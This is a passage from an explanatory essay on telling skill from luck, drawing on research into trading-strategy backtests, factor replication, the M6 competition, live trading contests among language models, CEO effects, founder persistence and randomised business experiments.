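Professional products show a similar decline. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, compared the backtests of 215 rule-based strategies sold by investment banks with their performance after launch. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73 percent, which would turn a ratio of 1.2 into about 0.3. The most complex strategies had a fall more than 30 percentage points larger than the simplest. Changes in the market could explain part of the overall decline, but they less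 obviously explain why complex strategies fell further. Overfitting would be expected to have that effect, because a complex strategy has more settings to adjust.

### Do published factors replicate?

Finance researchers have searched the same stock-market data for new factors for decades, so the number of trials is a problem for the whole field. In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) counted 316 published factors and argued that a new one should have a t-statistic above 3. They concluded that most claimed findings are probably false, as Bailey and colleagues report.

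The higher bar is meant to account for tests that nobody published. If researchers had tried 3,000 worthless factors, about 150 would have t-statistics beyond 1.96 by luck, but only about eight would be beyond 3. The higher bar therefore reduces false discoveries, but it also rejects some real ones, so a factor with a t-statistic of 2.5 fails it but could still be real.

*Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) supported the pessimists. It retested 452 published patterns, giving little weight to very small companies, and found that 65 percent had a t-statistic below 1.96.

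Chen and Zimmermann (2022) reached almost the opposite result in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*. They followed the original methods closely and looked separately at 161 predictors for which the original papers had clear evidence. The t-statistic was again above 1.96 for 98 percent of these. This shows that the original calculations were sound, but it can't rule out selection, since a lucky result in old data will reappear when someone repeats the calculation.

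*Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2020) estimates that correcting for selection reduces the returns of published predictors by only about 12 percent. The argument depends on how widely the t-statistics vary. If published factors were only lucky draws with t-statistics above 1.96, about 5 percent of them would also be above 3. The actual share is much higher, so luck alone can't explain the published results.

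*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) uses a related statistical model, which starts by assuming that each factor has an alpha of zero, then adjusts this using the factor's own returns and those of similar factors. Suppose a factor has an estimated alpha of 4 percent a year and a standard error of 1.5, so its t-statistic is 2.7. If the true alphas of factors have a standard deviation of 3 points around zero, the best estimate for this one is 3.2 percent, and the chance that it is positive is about 99 percent. If the standard deviation is only half a point, the best estimate is 0.4 percent and the chance is about 80 percent. Researchers can estimate this standard deviation from a large collection of factors, but not from a single t-statistic.

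| Study | What counts as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | t-statistic of at least 1.96 with little weight on tiny companies, for all 452 patterns | 35 percent |
| Chen and Zimmermann | t-statistic above 1.96 with the original method, for 161 predictors with clear original evidence | 98 percent |
| Jensen and colleagues | Reliably positive alpha after removing market exposure, for factors that were significant in the original study | about 82 percent |

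The studies therefore disagree partly because they count different things. Hou and colleagues include patterns for which the original evidence was weak, and they measure returns without first removing market exposure. Jensen and colleagues have the strongest reply to the charge of data mining, because they also tested the factors in 93 countries. Researchers had found most of the factors in US data, and most also worked outside the United States. It seems likely that most of the well-supported factors were real patterns in past returns. This doesn't show that a trader could profit from them now, because the figures in the table are before trading costs and a real pattern can fade after publication.

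The optimists' argument also doesn't apply to a new search by a machine. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) estimates the winner's true ratio, and points out that the strategy with the highest observed ratio may not have the highest true one. A rough estimate is possible for Gencay's winner. His bar of 1.21 implies that the 102 ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. Luck alone would give 0.45 over five years, so the true ratios could differ only slightly. If they were centred on zero, the best estimate for the strategy that scored 1.69 would be about 0.2. Its ratio over the next four years was 0.18, but the close match is partly a coincidence, because the interval around that figure is wide and the strategies overlap.

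## Testing live in a market that changes and reacts

In a live test, a strategy trades at prices as they arrive, and the tester records each decision before anyone knows the outcome. This rules out look-ahead, and a language model can't have memorized the outcomes in training. If the orders are real, the trader also learns what prices she can get, whereas a backtester has to assume them. Only 47 of the 80 systems Xia and colleagues examined came with an account of how orders turned into trades.

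The main drawback of live testing is that each day happens only once. Wang points out that a model released next year can never trade the days covered by today's leaderboard. The market may also only rise during the test, and evidence builds up slowly. Across 26 of Wang's runs, most of them about a year long, the 95 percent interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide. A measured ratio of 1 is therefore consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3.

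### From paper trading to real money

Traders usually begin with paper trading, in which a program records the orders it would have placed at live prices. This tests the data feed and the code, but the trades are imaginary. Suppose a paper trader offers to buy a share at $50.00, and the price touches $50.00 before rising to $50.40. The program records a purchase and a gain. In a real market, buyers ahead of her in the queue might have taken all the shares available at $50.00, leaving her with none. If the price had kept falling, she would almost certainly have bought the share and lost money on it.

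A trader can measure this error by trading a small account with real money and comparing each real order with its paper version. Because the same market moves affect both, she needs far less data than she would to test her skill. If 200 real orders cost an average of 4 basis points more than their paper versions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 basis points, the t-statistic is 2.8. But a small account can't show how much her orders would move the price if she traded a hundred times as much.

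Contests put many traders or models through the same days, so none gains from starting in a better month. But picking the best of many again risks mistaking luck for skill, and prizes may change how people trade.

### The M6 competition

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest of 12 four-week rounds, held from March 2022 to February 2023. Before each round, teams forecast how 100 assets, half of them US stocks and half exchange-traded funds, would rank by return. They also chose a portfolio from these assets and could bet on rising or falling prices. The organisers calculated returns from closing prices without deducting trading costs. They offered $300,000 in prizes, and the full-year ranking had 163 teams.

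For each asset, a team gave the probability that its return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. The score for one asset was

⅕ × the sum of (cumulative outcome − cumulative forecast)²,

with lower scores being better. A team that gave every fifth a probability of 20 percent scored 0.08 on an asset that finished in the middle fifth, 0.12 on one in a neighbouring fifth, and 0.24 on one at the top or bottom. Its average was always 0.16, which served as the benchmark for forecasts. The benchmark for investments was a portfolio with equal amounts of all 100 assets.

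Of the 163 teams in the full-year ranking, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark, and 11 beat both. If the two abilities were unrelated, we would expect about 11 teams to beat both (38 × 47 ÷ 163). The correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04.

One possible reason is that a team can forecast well without knowing which way prices will go. Suppose a volatile share has a 35 percent chance of finishing in the top fifth, a 35 percent chance of finishing in the bottom fifth, and a 10 percent chance of finishing in each of the other three. A team that knows this has an expected score of 0.19 on that share, compared with 0.20 for the 20 percent forecast, but it still has no reason to buy the share or bet against it.

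Three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all 12 rounds, but none beat the investment benchmark every time. Forecast scores may be steadier because each round tests 100 forecasts, while a portfolio produces a single return. Many of the year-long records also contain few decisions. Only 26 teams made a new submission in every round, and 39 kept their first submission all year.

### Could the M6 ranking be luck?

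*Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the teams' Sharpe ratios ranged from −1.76 to 2.58. For 163 independent teams over 238 trading days, the formula for the best of many worthless strategies gives an expected best ratio of about 2.8. The real teams held overlapping portfolios, which lowers that figure, but the winner's result still doesn't clearly exceed what luck could produce.

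Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether all the teams could have had the same true ratio. The standard test was useless because it found differences in every simulation of 163 equally good teams. Staněk therefore used the real portfolios, tossing a virtual coin for each team and round to decide whether to reverse all the team's positions, which made its expected return zero. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value was 0.926, so differences as large as the real ones were common when no team had any skill.

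This doesn't prove that the teams were equally good, because a one-year contest is bad at finding skill. Staněk simulated contests in which one team followed a particular approach and the other 162 chose positions at random:

| The team's approach | Expected score | Chance of first place | Chance of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 3.0 | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| Equal amounts of all assets | 6.4 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
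| Some ability to predict returns | 11.8 | 1.5% | 14.6% |
| Positions chosen to reach first place | −6.8 | 1.9% | 8.8% |

The score is the total return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns. The team that could predict returns had nearly twice the expected score of the equal portfolio but usually missed the top ten. The team that aimed for first place was a worse investor than one choosing at random, yet it won most often. It bet on falling prices while most rivals bet on rising ones, and copied those rivals once it was ahead. This also made it more likely to finish near the bottom, but the contest didn't penalize that. In the real contest, teams that bet on falling prices more than the median team did took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year.

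Schneider and colleagues used another test and got a different result, rejecting the hypothesis that every team had an alpha of zero. This is weak support for skill among the winners, because only 12 teams had individually significant alphas, when luck alone would give about eight, and 11 of the 12 were negative. The test may also be unreliable with so many teams and so few days, as the standard version of Staněk's test was.

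A team's returns in one month were also a poor guide to its returns in the next. Schneider and colleagues calculated that $100 moved each month into the ten teams with the best returns the month before would have shrunk to $87.46, while $100 moved into the ten worst would have grown to $106.95. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that market efficiency held for most teams but not for the best ones, though they also say that a year is too short to separate skill from luck. Their caution about luck seems better supported than their conclusion that the best teams were an exception.

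### AI models in live arenas

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. The models divided imaginary money among 15 US stocks and cash, and separately among bets on Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of events. Yu and colleagues assumed that the trades would not affect prices, a safer assumption for Nvidia shares than for a bet with few buyers.

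All 21 models made money in stocks, with returns from 1.8 to 6.3 percent. On Polymarket, 17 lost money and returns ranged from −58 to +21 percent. GPT-4.1 had the best return in stocks but lost 34 percent on Polymarket. The models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets had a near-zero correlation. Yu and colleagues infer that success in one market doesn't carry over to the other, but the ratios would also be uncorrelated if they were mostly noise.

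A rough calculation suggests that luck could explain the ranking in stocks. Over 50 days, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 2.2, but much of that error is common to all the models because they held similar stocks. Random portfolios of ten M6 assets, all bets on rising prices, had an average correlation of 0.87 with each other. If the models' portfolios were as closely correlated, luck alone would give their Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of about 0.8, compared with the roughly 0.6 observed across the 21 ratios.

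Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions were random by replacing each day's portfolio with one from a few days earlier. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2 percentage points, which suggests that the models made some use of current information. In stocks, a two-day delay slightly raised returns. The models' general ability, measured by people's votes on their answers, had a correlation of 0.05 with stock returns and −0.38 with Polymarket returns. With only 21 models, both correlations are compatible with no relationship.

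Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1, uses real money. In its first season, six models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 for about two and a half weeks, ending on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max down to $4,126 for GPT-5. Together the models lost about 30 percent of their starting money.

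The balances changed so fast that the ranking depended heavily on the closing date. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* reports that at one point during the season, DeepSeek was up 46 percent and GPT-5 was down 75 percent. From then until the end, DeepSeek's balance fell by about 28 percent and GPT-5's grew by about 65 percent. Qwen3 Max took first place only at the very end, according to Nof1's founder.

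The next season was a two-week contest in US technology stocks. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that eight models traded $10,000 in each of four competitions with different instructions. The models lost about a third of the money overall, and only six of the 32 accounts made a profit. Four of those six belonged to Grok 4.20, which gained 12 percent on average, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*.

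If the six profits had fallen at random among the 32 accounts, the chance of some model making money in all four competitions would have been about 1 in 300. This is good evidence that Grok did something different from the others, but not that it picked better stocks. The four competitions covered the same two weeks, so Grok could have made money in all of them through a single habit. In one competition, Grok made 158 trades while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions, so lower trading costs may explain part of Grok's lead. Nof1's founder told Business Standard that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones. When models differ in this way, their ranking can depend on whether the market rises or falls.

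Flat Circle, a blog that follows 11 such arenas, found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two. Wang notes that thousands of AI agents also trade with their users' money. Their returns are hard to use as a test of the underlying models if users choose their own instructions, stakes and starting dates. The models in LiveTradeBench and these two Alpha Arena seasons date from 2025 or earlier, so their losses are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

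### Why an edge fades

A strategy may do worse live than in a backtest because its past success was partly luck, or because other traders have started to use it. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff separated these two causes in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They followed 97 published predictors of stock returns through three periods: the years the original study covered, the time from then until its publication, and the years after publication.

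Average returns were 26 percent lower in the second period, before publication, and 58 percent lower in the third, after it. A predictor that had earned 1 percent a month would earn 0.74 percent and then 0.42 percent. Few investors could have read the study describing a predictor before it came out, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent as an upper limit on the effect of luck and data mining. They attribute the further drop to investors who learned from the publication. Some of the early decline may also come from investors who read drafts, which often circulate for years.

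Berkshire Hathaway's record shows a similar change. Makridakis and colleagues find that the company's compounded yearly gain exceeded the S&P 500's by 15.6 percentage points from 1965 to 2002, but was not clearly different from it from 2003 to 2022. They suggest that imitation was a major reason and that the company's growing size may also have mattered. But they chose the dividing year after seeing the results, and luck can still have a large effect over 20 years. If Berkshire's yearly lead over the index had a standard deviation of 15 points, its 20-year average would have a standard error of 3.4 points.

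When a trader's edge fades, price impact makes her profit fall faster than the edge itself. Under Wang's square-root rule, she makes the most money at the order size where impact takes two-thirds of the gain left after her other costs. In the earlier example, where the best order earned about $370, halving the gain left after other costs would cut the best order to a quarter of its size and the profit to an eighth, about $46.

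Many funds with the same positions can move prices as one very large fund would. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied such an episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*. They simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losing stocks and bets against its winners. It lost nearly 7 percent from 7 to 9 August, then gained almost 6 percent on 10 August. They infer from prices, without having seen the funds' trades, that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, which caused losses at funds with similar holdings and led them to sell too. The fast rebound fits forced selling better than it fits bad news about the companies. A live record that misses such a week makes a strategy used by many funds look safer than it is.

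Competition is unlikely to remove every reward for research. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn back the cost of gathering it, so people would stop, and prices would no longer reflect it. A fund that spends $2 million a year on research to earn an extra 1 percent on $200 million has an edge before costs but only breaks even on the research. If AI models make the same research cheaper, a smaller edge covers its cost, and competition can push the reward lower.

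### When the edge fades faster than the evidence grows

If a strategy keeps a Sharpe ratio of 1, its expected t-statistic passes 1.96 in about four years. A fading strategy may never get there. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that

- the true ratio starts at 1 and halves every three years;
- the volatility is constant and the returns are independent;
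- the tester knows how fast the edge fades and gives each return a weight in proportion to the edge expected at that time, which is the best possible weighting.

The square of the expected t-statistic is then the sum of the squared ratio over time. The squared ratio halves every year and a half, so even over an endless record its sum is only

3 ÷ (2 × ln 2) = 2.16,

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The square root of 2.16 is 1.47, so the expected t-statistic can never pass 1.47.

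| Years of live trading | Expected t, ratio stays at 1 | Expected t, fading ratio, best weights | Expected t, fading ratio, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 1.47 | 1.17 |

With equal weights, the expected t-statistic peaks at 1.33 after about five and a half years and then falls, because the later years add more noise than evidence. Individual strategies can still do better than expected, and about 31 percent of those with an expected t of 1.47 would exceed 1.96. For the expected t itself to reach 1.96, the starting ratio would have to be at least 1.33, or the edge would have to take at least 5.3 years to halve.

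The limit matters much less for a market maker whose ratio starts at 10, since a few weeks of trading are enough. It applies to a single strategy, not to the person who finds strategies. If a trader replaces her strategy every three years with a new one that starts at 1, the expected t-statistic of her combined record passes 1.96 after about seven years. Such a record is evidence that she can keep finding new strategies, but it doesn't show that her latest one works.

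### Windows, retraining and stopping rules

Traders often deal with a changing market by using a rolling window, which drops old data as new data arrives. After nine years, the fading strategy has a true ratio of 0.125. Its true ratio averages 0.42 over all nine years, well above its current value, and 0.18 over the last three. But a three-year estimate has a standard error of 0.58, compared with 0.33 for nine years. Counting both the sampling error and the gap between the average and current ratios, the estimate typically misses the current ratio by about 0.58 with the three-year window and 0.45 with the full record. In this case, keeping the old data gives a more accurate estimate, even though the strategy performed better in those years than it does now.

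Retraining a model on recent data has a different drawback, because each new version starts without a live record. If a developer retrains every quarter, no version has more than three months of live results. Combining the quarterly results tests the retraining procedure, provided the procedure doesn't change.

The developer also has to set aside recent data, from after the training period, to check each version. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reports a test of AI agents that ranked futures contracts. In 26 of 28 runs, the agents scored more than 0.2 higher on randomly chosen days than in a private test, which is a large difference for a rank correlation. The gaps were smaller when the days were in chronological order, probably because a random day often falls between two training days with similar market conditions.

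A stopping rule limits a trader's losses, but it also stops her from collecting more evidence about a strategy. Suppose she closes any strategy that falls 10 percent below its starting value, measured relative to cash, and each strategy has a volatility of 10 percent a year. Within three years she would close about 56 percent of worthless strategies, but also about 30 percent of strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5. She would never find out which of the closed strategies would have recovered.

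Stopping early after good results causes the opposite error. If a tester checks a worthless strategy at ten evenly spaced dates and stops as soon as its t-statistic is beyond 1.96 in either direction, the chance of a false result is about 19 percent instead of 5. To keep the chance at 5 percent, she can raise the threshold to about 2.56 at every check. A strategy with a constant Sharpe ratio of 1 then needs about six and a half years for its expected t-statistic to reach the threshold, compared with just under four years if she checks only once.

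## Judging managers and founders by company results

A fund manager with a small edge and 400 independent bets a year needs about four years to show that she has it. In the same four years, a chief executive may make five large decisions, such as buying a competitor or closing a factory. Company results are hard to use as a test of skill for other reasons too:

- No market prices each decision. A trader can look up what any of her shares is worth today, but a company that opens a factory and replaces its software in the same year reports a single profit.
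- Many people contribute. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers from 2004 to 2017. The other managers had important effects on company performance, though smaller than those of the chief executives.
- No index shows what the company would have earned under someone else. The average of its competitors is a rough substitute, because each competitor has different factories, customers and debts.

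### Revenue, profit and cash

It isn't even clear which result to use. Suppose Nadia and Tom each run a software company, and the two companies were identical a year ago. The table gives their results in millions of dollars.

| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60 | 40 |
| Costs | 58 | 35 |
| Profit | 2 | 5 |
| Effect of early and late payments | +4 | −6 |
| Cash from running the business | 6 | −1 |

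Nadia sells yearly contracts at low prices, and her customers pay in advance. By the end of the year, the money she holds for service she hasn't yet provided has grown by $4 million, and she can't count that money as revenue yet. Tom charges full price but gives his customers months to pay. His revenue includes $6 million that they still owe him.

Nadia did better on revenue and cash, and Tom did better on profit. Who managed better depends on what happens next. If Tom's customers pay in January, his cash shortage disappears, but if some of them go bankrupt owing $4 million, his actual profit was only $1 million. Nadia's low prices were a good investment if her customers renew at higher ones. Managers also have some choice about when to record sales and costs, so reported profit depends partly on their decisions.

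### Pay for luck

A board could reduce the effect of luck by subtracting any part of a result that the chief executive obviously didn't cause. *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2001) tested whether boards do this, starting with the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. When Saudi Arabia decided at the end of 1985 to produce more oil, the price fell sharply through no fault of American chief executives.

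Bertrand and Mullainathan first used the oil price to predict each company's performance, which isolated the changes that came from luck. They then measured how pay responded to those changes. They also studied large companies in many industries from 1984 to 1991, with exchange rates as the source of luck. A strong dollar makes foreign competitors' goods cheaper. If boards ignored luck when setting pay, the last column of the table would contain only zeros.

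| Improvement in performance | Rise in pay, all causes | Rise in pay, luck only |
|---|---|---|
| Oil companies: accounting return up 1 percentage point | 0.8% | 2.15% |
| Oil companies: shareholders' wealth up 1% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Companies with foreign competitors: profit up $1,000 | 17 cents | 35 cents |

The estimates for luck are too imprecise to show that boards pay more for luck than for other gains, but they do rule out that boards removed the effect of oil prices from pay. Pay and the oil price moved in the same direction in 12 of 17 years, and in the other five the oil price fell while pay rose. Executives seem to have gained from good luck without always losing from bad luck.

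Three possible defences of paying executives for luck are open to doubt. The first is that oil executives may be worth more to other employers when oil is expensive, so a board has to pay more to keep them. But Bertrand and Mullainathan found no sign that executives changed jobs more often in good times. The second is that a board may want to reward an executive who saw the price rise coming, but the average executive got a raise too, and they can't all have been unusually farsighted. The third is that separating luck from performance is too difficult. This is less convincing for companies with a large shareholder on the board, because each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 percent. That suggests some boards can remove part of the luck from pay when somebody has a strong reason to insist.

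The practice has continued. Using more recent data, *As Luck Would Have It*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that a 10 percent rise in oil prices increases executive pay at energy companies by 2 percent.

### How much depends on the chief executive

An executive's pay can follow luck even if her decisions matter a great deal. To estimate how much they matter, researchers use variance decomposition, which divides the differences in company performance among several causes. The usual measure of performance is return on assets, meaning profit divided by the value of everything the company owns. The method works as follows:

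- Predict each company's return in each year from the average for that year, and record how much of the variation this explains.
- Add the average for the industry, then the average for the company, and record how much more each explains.
- Add the average for each chief executive's time in office. The further share that this explains is the CEO effect.

Suppose a company returned 4, 6 and 5 percent under one chief executive and 9, 11 and 10 percent under the next, in years that were otherwise alike. The two averages, 5 and 10, explain 90 percent of the variation. The method attributes that share to the change of chief executive, even if the new chief executive only inherited a successful product.

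In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) argued that much of the measured CEO effect is chance. He found an effect of 17.7 percent in real data. When he replaced every company's returns with random numbers but kept the companies and executives the same, he still found an effect of 13.3 percent. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent could clearly be distinguished from chance.

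Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test and explained why random numbers give this result. Their sample had 20,348 yearly returns from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives, so the last step adds 2,228 averages to the company averages. In random data, each extra average explains about 1/20,348 of the variation by chance, so together they explain about 11 percent. The table gives the CEO effect in percent.

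| Method | Real data | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza | 17.7 | 13.3 |
| Quigley and Graffin, same method | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Same method, corrected for the number of averages | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Multilevel model | 21.8 | 0.1 |

Fitza subtracts too much. His random data consist entirely of noise, but noise makes up only about 54 percent of the variation in Quigley and Graffin's real data. Noise should therefore inflate the CEO effect in the real data by about 54 percent of 11 points, or 6 points, which leaves about 12 points. The multilevel model avoids this inflation by estimating how much executives' averages differ beyond what the yearly ups and downs would produce. Fama and French used a similar idea to estimate how much skill existed among fund managers.

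Neither correction removes luck that lasts an executive's whole tenure. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she became head of General Motors. They argue that such luck hides some executives' skill as often as it exaggerates others', so it should cancel out across many executives.

The CEO effect is a variance, so that argument, which works for an average, doesn't apply to it. Suppose half of all executives add 2 points to their company's return and half subtract 2, which gives a variance of 4. Lasting luck also adds or subtracts 2 points at random. A quarter of the executives then end up at +4, half at 0 and a quarter at −4, so the variance is 8. Luck cancels the effect of skill for half of the executives, but the measured CEO effect still doubles.

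Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method researchers use. The random numbers in his first study were independent from year to year, but real luck can carry over from one year to the next. Quigley and Graffin seem right about the statistical error in that study, but correcting it doesn't show how much of the remaining effect is skill. Quigley et al. (2021) still describe the effect as meaningfully large.

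The answer greatly changes the assessment of a single executive. Suppose that over her five years in charge, her company's return averages 4 points more than its year, industry and history would predict. With the shares from the multilevel model, and the company's normal return treated as known, the best estimate of her contribution is about 2.7 points if the whole CEO effect is skill and about 1.4 points if half of it is lasting luck. More years in the same job wouldn't separate skill from lasting luck, because the luck would last too.

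Executives' decisions also take time to affect company results. When Quigley and Graffin matched executives to their companies' returns two or three years later, the CEO effect fell substantially. Nobody knows how much of a company's performance in an executive's first years is due to their predecessor.

### How many good years rule out chance

An investor might look for a few companies that have done well for a long time, instead of dividing up the variation among all companies. She can't judge their records by comparing them with coin tosses, because company results persist for ordinary reasons such as long contracts. Suppose 1,000 companies are in the top tenth this year, and each year a company in the top tenth has a 60 percent chance of staying there the next year. About 130 of them will be in the top tenth for five years in a row, including this one. If each year's top tenth were drawn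 at random, the expected number would be 0.1.

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, compared US companies from 1965 to 2008 with a chance model in which a company's prospects for next year depend only on its rank this year. More real companies stayed near the top than the model predicted, so chance doesn't explain every long success. But the model also produced enough lucky winners to fool many observers, and Henderson and colleagues recommend especially strict standards for calling a company great.

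The benchmark may be too strict if researchers estimate the chances of staying at the top from real companies, because some of that persistence comes from good management, which the model then counts as chance. A company that passes may still owe its success to a patent, a good location or early luck whose effects grew. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, argue that anyone who infers ability from long success has to allow for this kind of cumulative advantage.

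### Founders who succeed twice

Founders offer a different test, because some of them start again with a new company. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, followed 8,753 founders whose companies received venture capital, which is money from firms that invest in young companies. A company counted as a success if it sold shares to the public, or applied to, by the end of 2007. After adjusting for industry, year and other differences, the chance of success was

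- 30 percent for founders who had succeeded before;
- 22 percent for founders who had failed before;
- 21 percent for first-time founders.

Since founders who had failed did little better than beginners, experience alone doesn't seem to help much. The figures are roughly what we would see if a fifth of founders were skilled and succeeded half the time, while the rest succeeded 15 percent of the time. One success would then raise the probability that a founder is skilled from 20 to about 45 percent. A single success would therefore be useful evidence of skill, though the founder would still be more likely to have been lucky.

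Gompers and colleagues tested whether successful founders were skilled at timing or at outperforming similar companies. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 percent eventually went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. A founder who started in 1983 therefore had good timing, while one who succeeded after starting in 1985 had outperformed similar companies. Good timing predicted success in the next company better than outperformance did, and founders who had good timing once were more likely to have it again, so Gompers and colleagues conclude that timing is a skill. But 61 percent of second companies were in the same industry as the first, so some founders may have benefited twice from one long boom.

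Reputation may explain part of the pattern too. Engineers and customers prefer to join a founder who has already succeeded, which makes the next company more likely to succeed even if the first success was luck. Gompers and colleagues found that first-time founders had a 21 percent chance of success with experienced investors and 14 percent with less experienced ones. For founders with an earlier success, the chance was about 32 percent with either kind of investor. This would happen if these founders were skilled enough to need less help, or if their reputation already brought them the help an experienced investor could have provided.

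The evidence for an effect of reputation is stronger among the investors themselves. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) studied American venture capital firms' investments from 1961 to 2008, about 20 percent of which led to a public offering. Each additional public offering among a firm's first ten investments predicted that the share of its later investments leading to one would be about 1.6 percentage points higher.

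About half of this advantage disappeared when Nanda and colleagues compared investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage of growth. To test whether the rest came from a talent for picking companies, they predicted each firm's early success from how other investors had done in the same places and years. Early success predicted this way can't come from the firm's own choice of companies, but just as much later success followed it. The early winners were also no better than others at choosing promising new industries and regions to move into.

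The early winners did get access to better deals. They joined larger groups of investors and backed companies at later stages, when less was uncertain. IESE Business School reports that this access accounts for up to 74 percent of the persistence. Someone choosing a venture capital firm might sensibly prefer one with early successes, even if those successes were luck, because they give the firm access to better deals.

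### Randomised trials of management

A developer can give two AI agents identical simulated shops, but nobody can run the same company twice under two different chief executives. Researchers can sometimes test a management practice, though, by introducing it in some randomly chosen workplaces and not in others. Prices, demand and the weather affect both groups, so the group without the practice serves as a benchmark, much as a market index does for a fund manager.

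*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial of this kind in large Indian textile firms. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that the trial began in 2008 with 17 firms around Mumbai. Their factories were often dirty and disorganised, and an average of 19 percent of workers spent their time checking and mending faulty cloth. The treated plants received five months of free consulting on practices such as quality control and stock management.

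The published article, *Does Management Matter?* (2013), reports that the new practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year and led firms to open more plants within three years. The exact figure is uncertain because the study included so few firms. But because the plants that got the consulting were chosen at random, the study is much better evidence that management causes good results than the fact that well-managed companies tend to be profitable. However, it tested management practices and didn't rank individual managers.

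The trial also weakens the argument that a company must be well run because it has survived. Competition hadn't forced the badly managed firms to close. The main reason firms hadn't adopted the practices earlier was that they lacked information about them.

### Online A/B tests

Internet companies constantly run randomised trials called A/B tests. A program randomly shows some users the current version of a website and others a new one, then compares the results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Microsoft property website that tested six designs of its "Find a home" box. The best new design raised revenue by almost 10 percent.

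These tests often show that people were wrong about their own ideas. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Managers also overlook good ideas. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter, describes a small change to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that went untested for months. The change raised revenue by 12 percent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly hurting users' experience.

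A/B tests on large websites can detect small effects because they include so many users. Suppose most users never click on an advertisement, and revenue averages $2 per user with a standard deviation of $20. The test needs about 3.9 million users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2 percent improvement. A company that split 5,000 customers into two groups could reliably detect only changes of about 80 percent or more.

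False discoveries are a much smaller problem in tests with enough users than in the search for skilled fund managers. If a third of 1,000 ideas work and each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does, about 267 good ideas will pass, along with about 17 worthless ones by luck.

Facebook also keeps what *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) calls a holdout group, users who see none of the changes under test. Comparing them with everyone else measures the combined effect of many decisions over a longer period. This is about as close as a business can get to subtracting an index from a team's results. It works only for decisions that a company can apply to some users and not others, so it can't be used to judge most mergers or new factories.

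### When a good test rewards a bad result

Randomisation deals with luck, but the tester still has to choose the right score. A bug in a Bing experiment once showed users very poor search results. According to Kohavi and colleagues, searches per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. People had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

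The test may have measured the effect on revenue perfectly well. The problem was that it ended before users had time to switch to another search engine. Kohavi and colleagues show where the extra searches came from by splitting the monthly total into three parts:

searches = users × sessions per user × searches per session.

Suppose 1,000 users have 10 sessions each and make 2 searches per session, or 20,000 searches in total. If a bug raises searches per session to 2.2, the total becomes 22,000. If annoyed users later cut back to 9 sessions each, the total falls to 19,800, even if nobody leaves for good. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend looking for increases in sessions per user, because satisfied users return more often. Searches per session should fall, as long as users still find what they need. The experiment's design fixes the number of users, so that number can't be part of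 the score.

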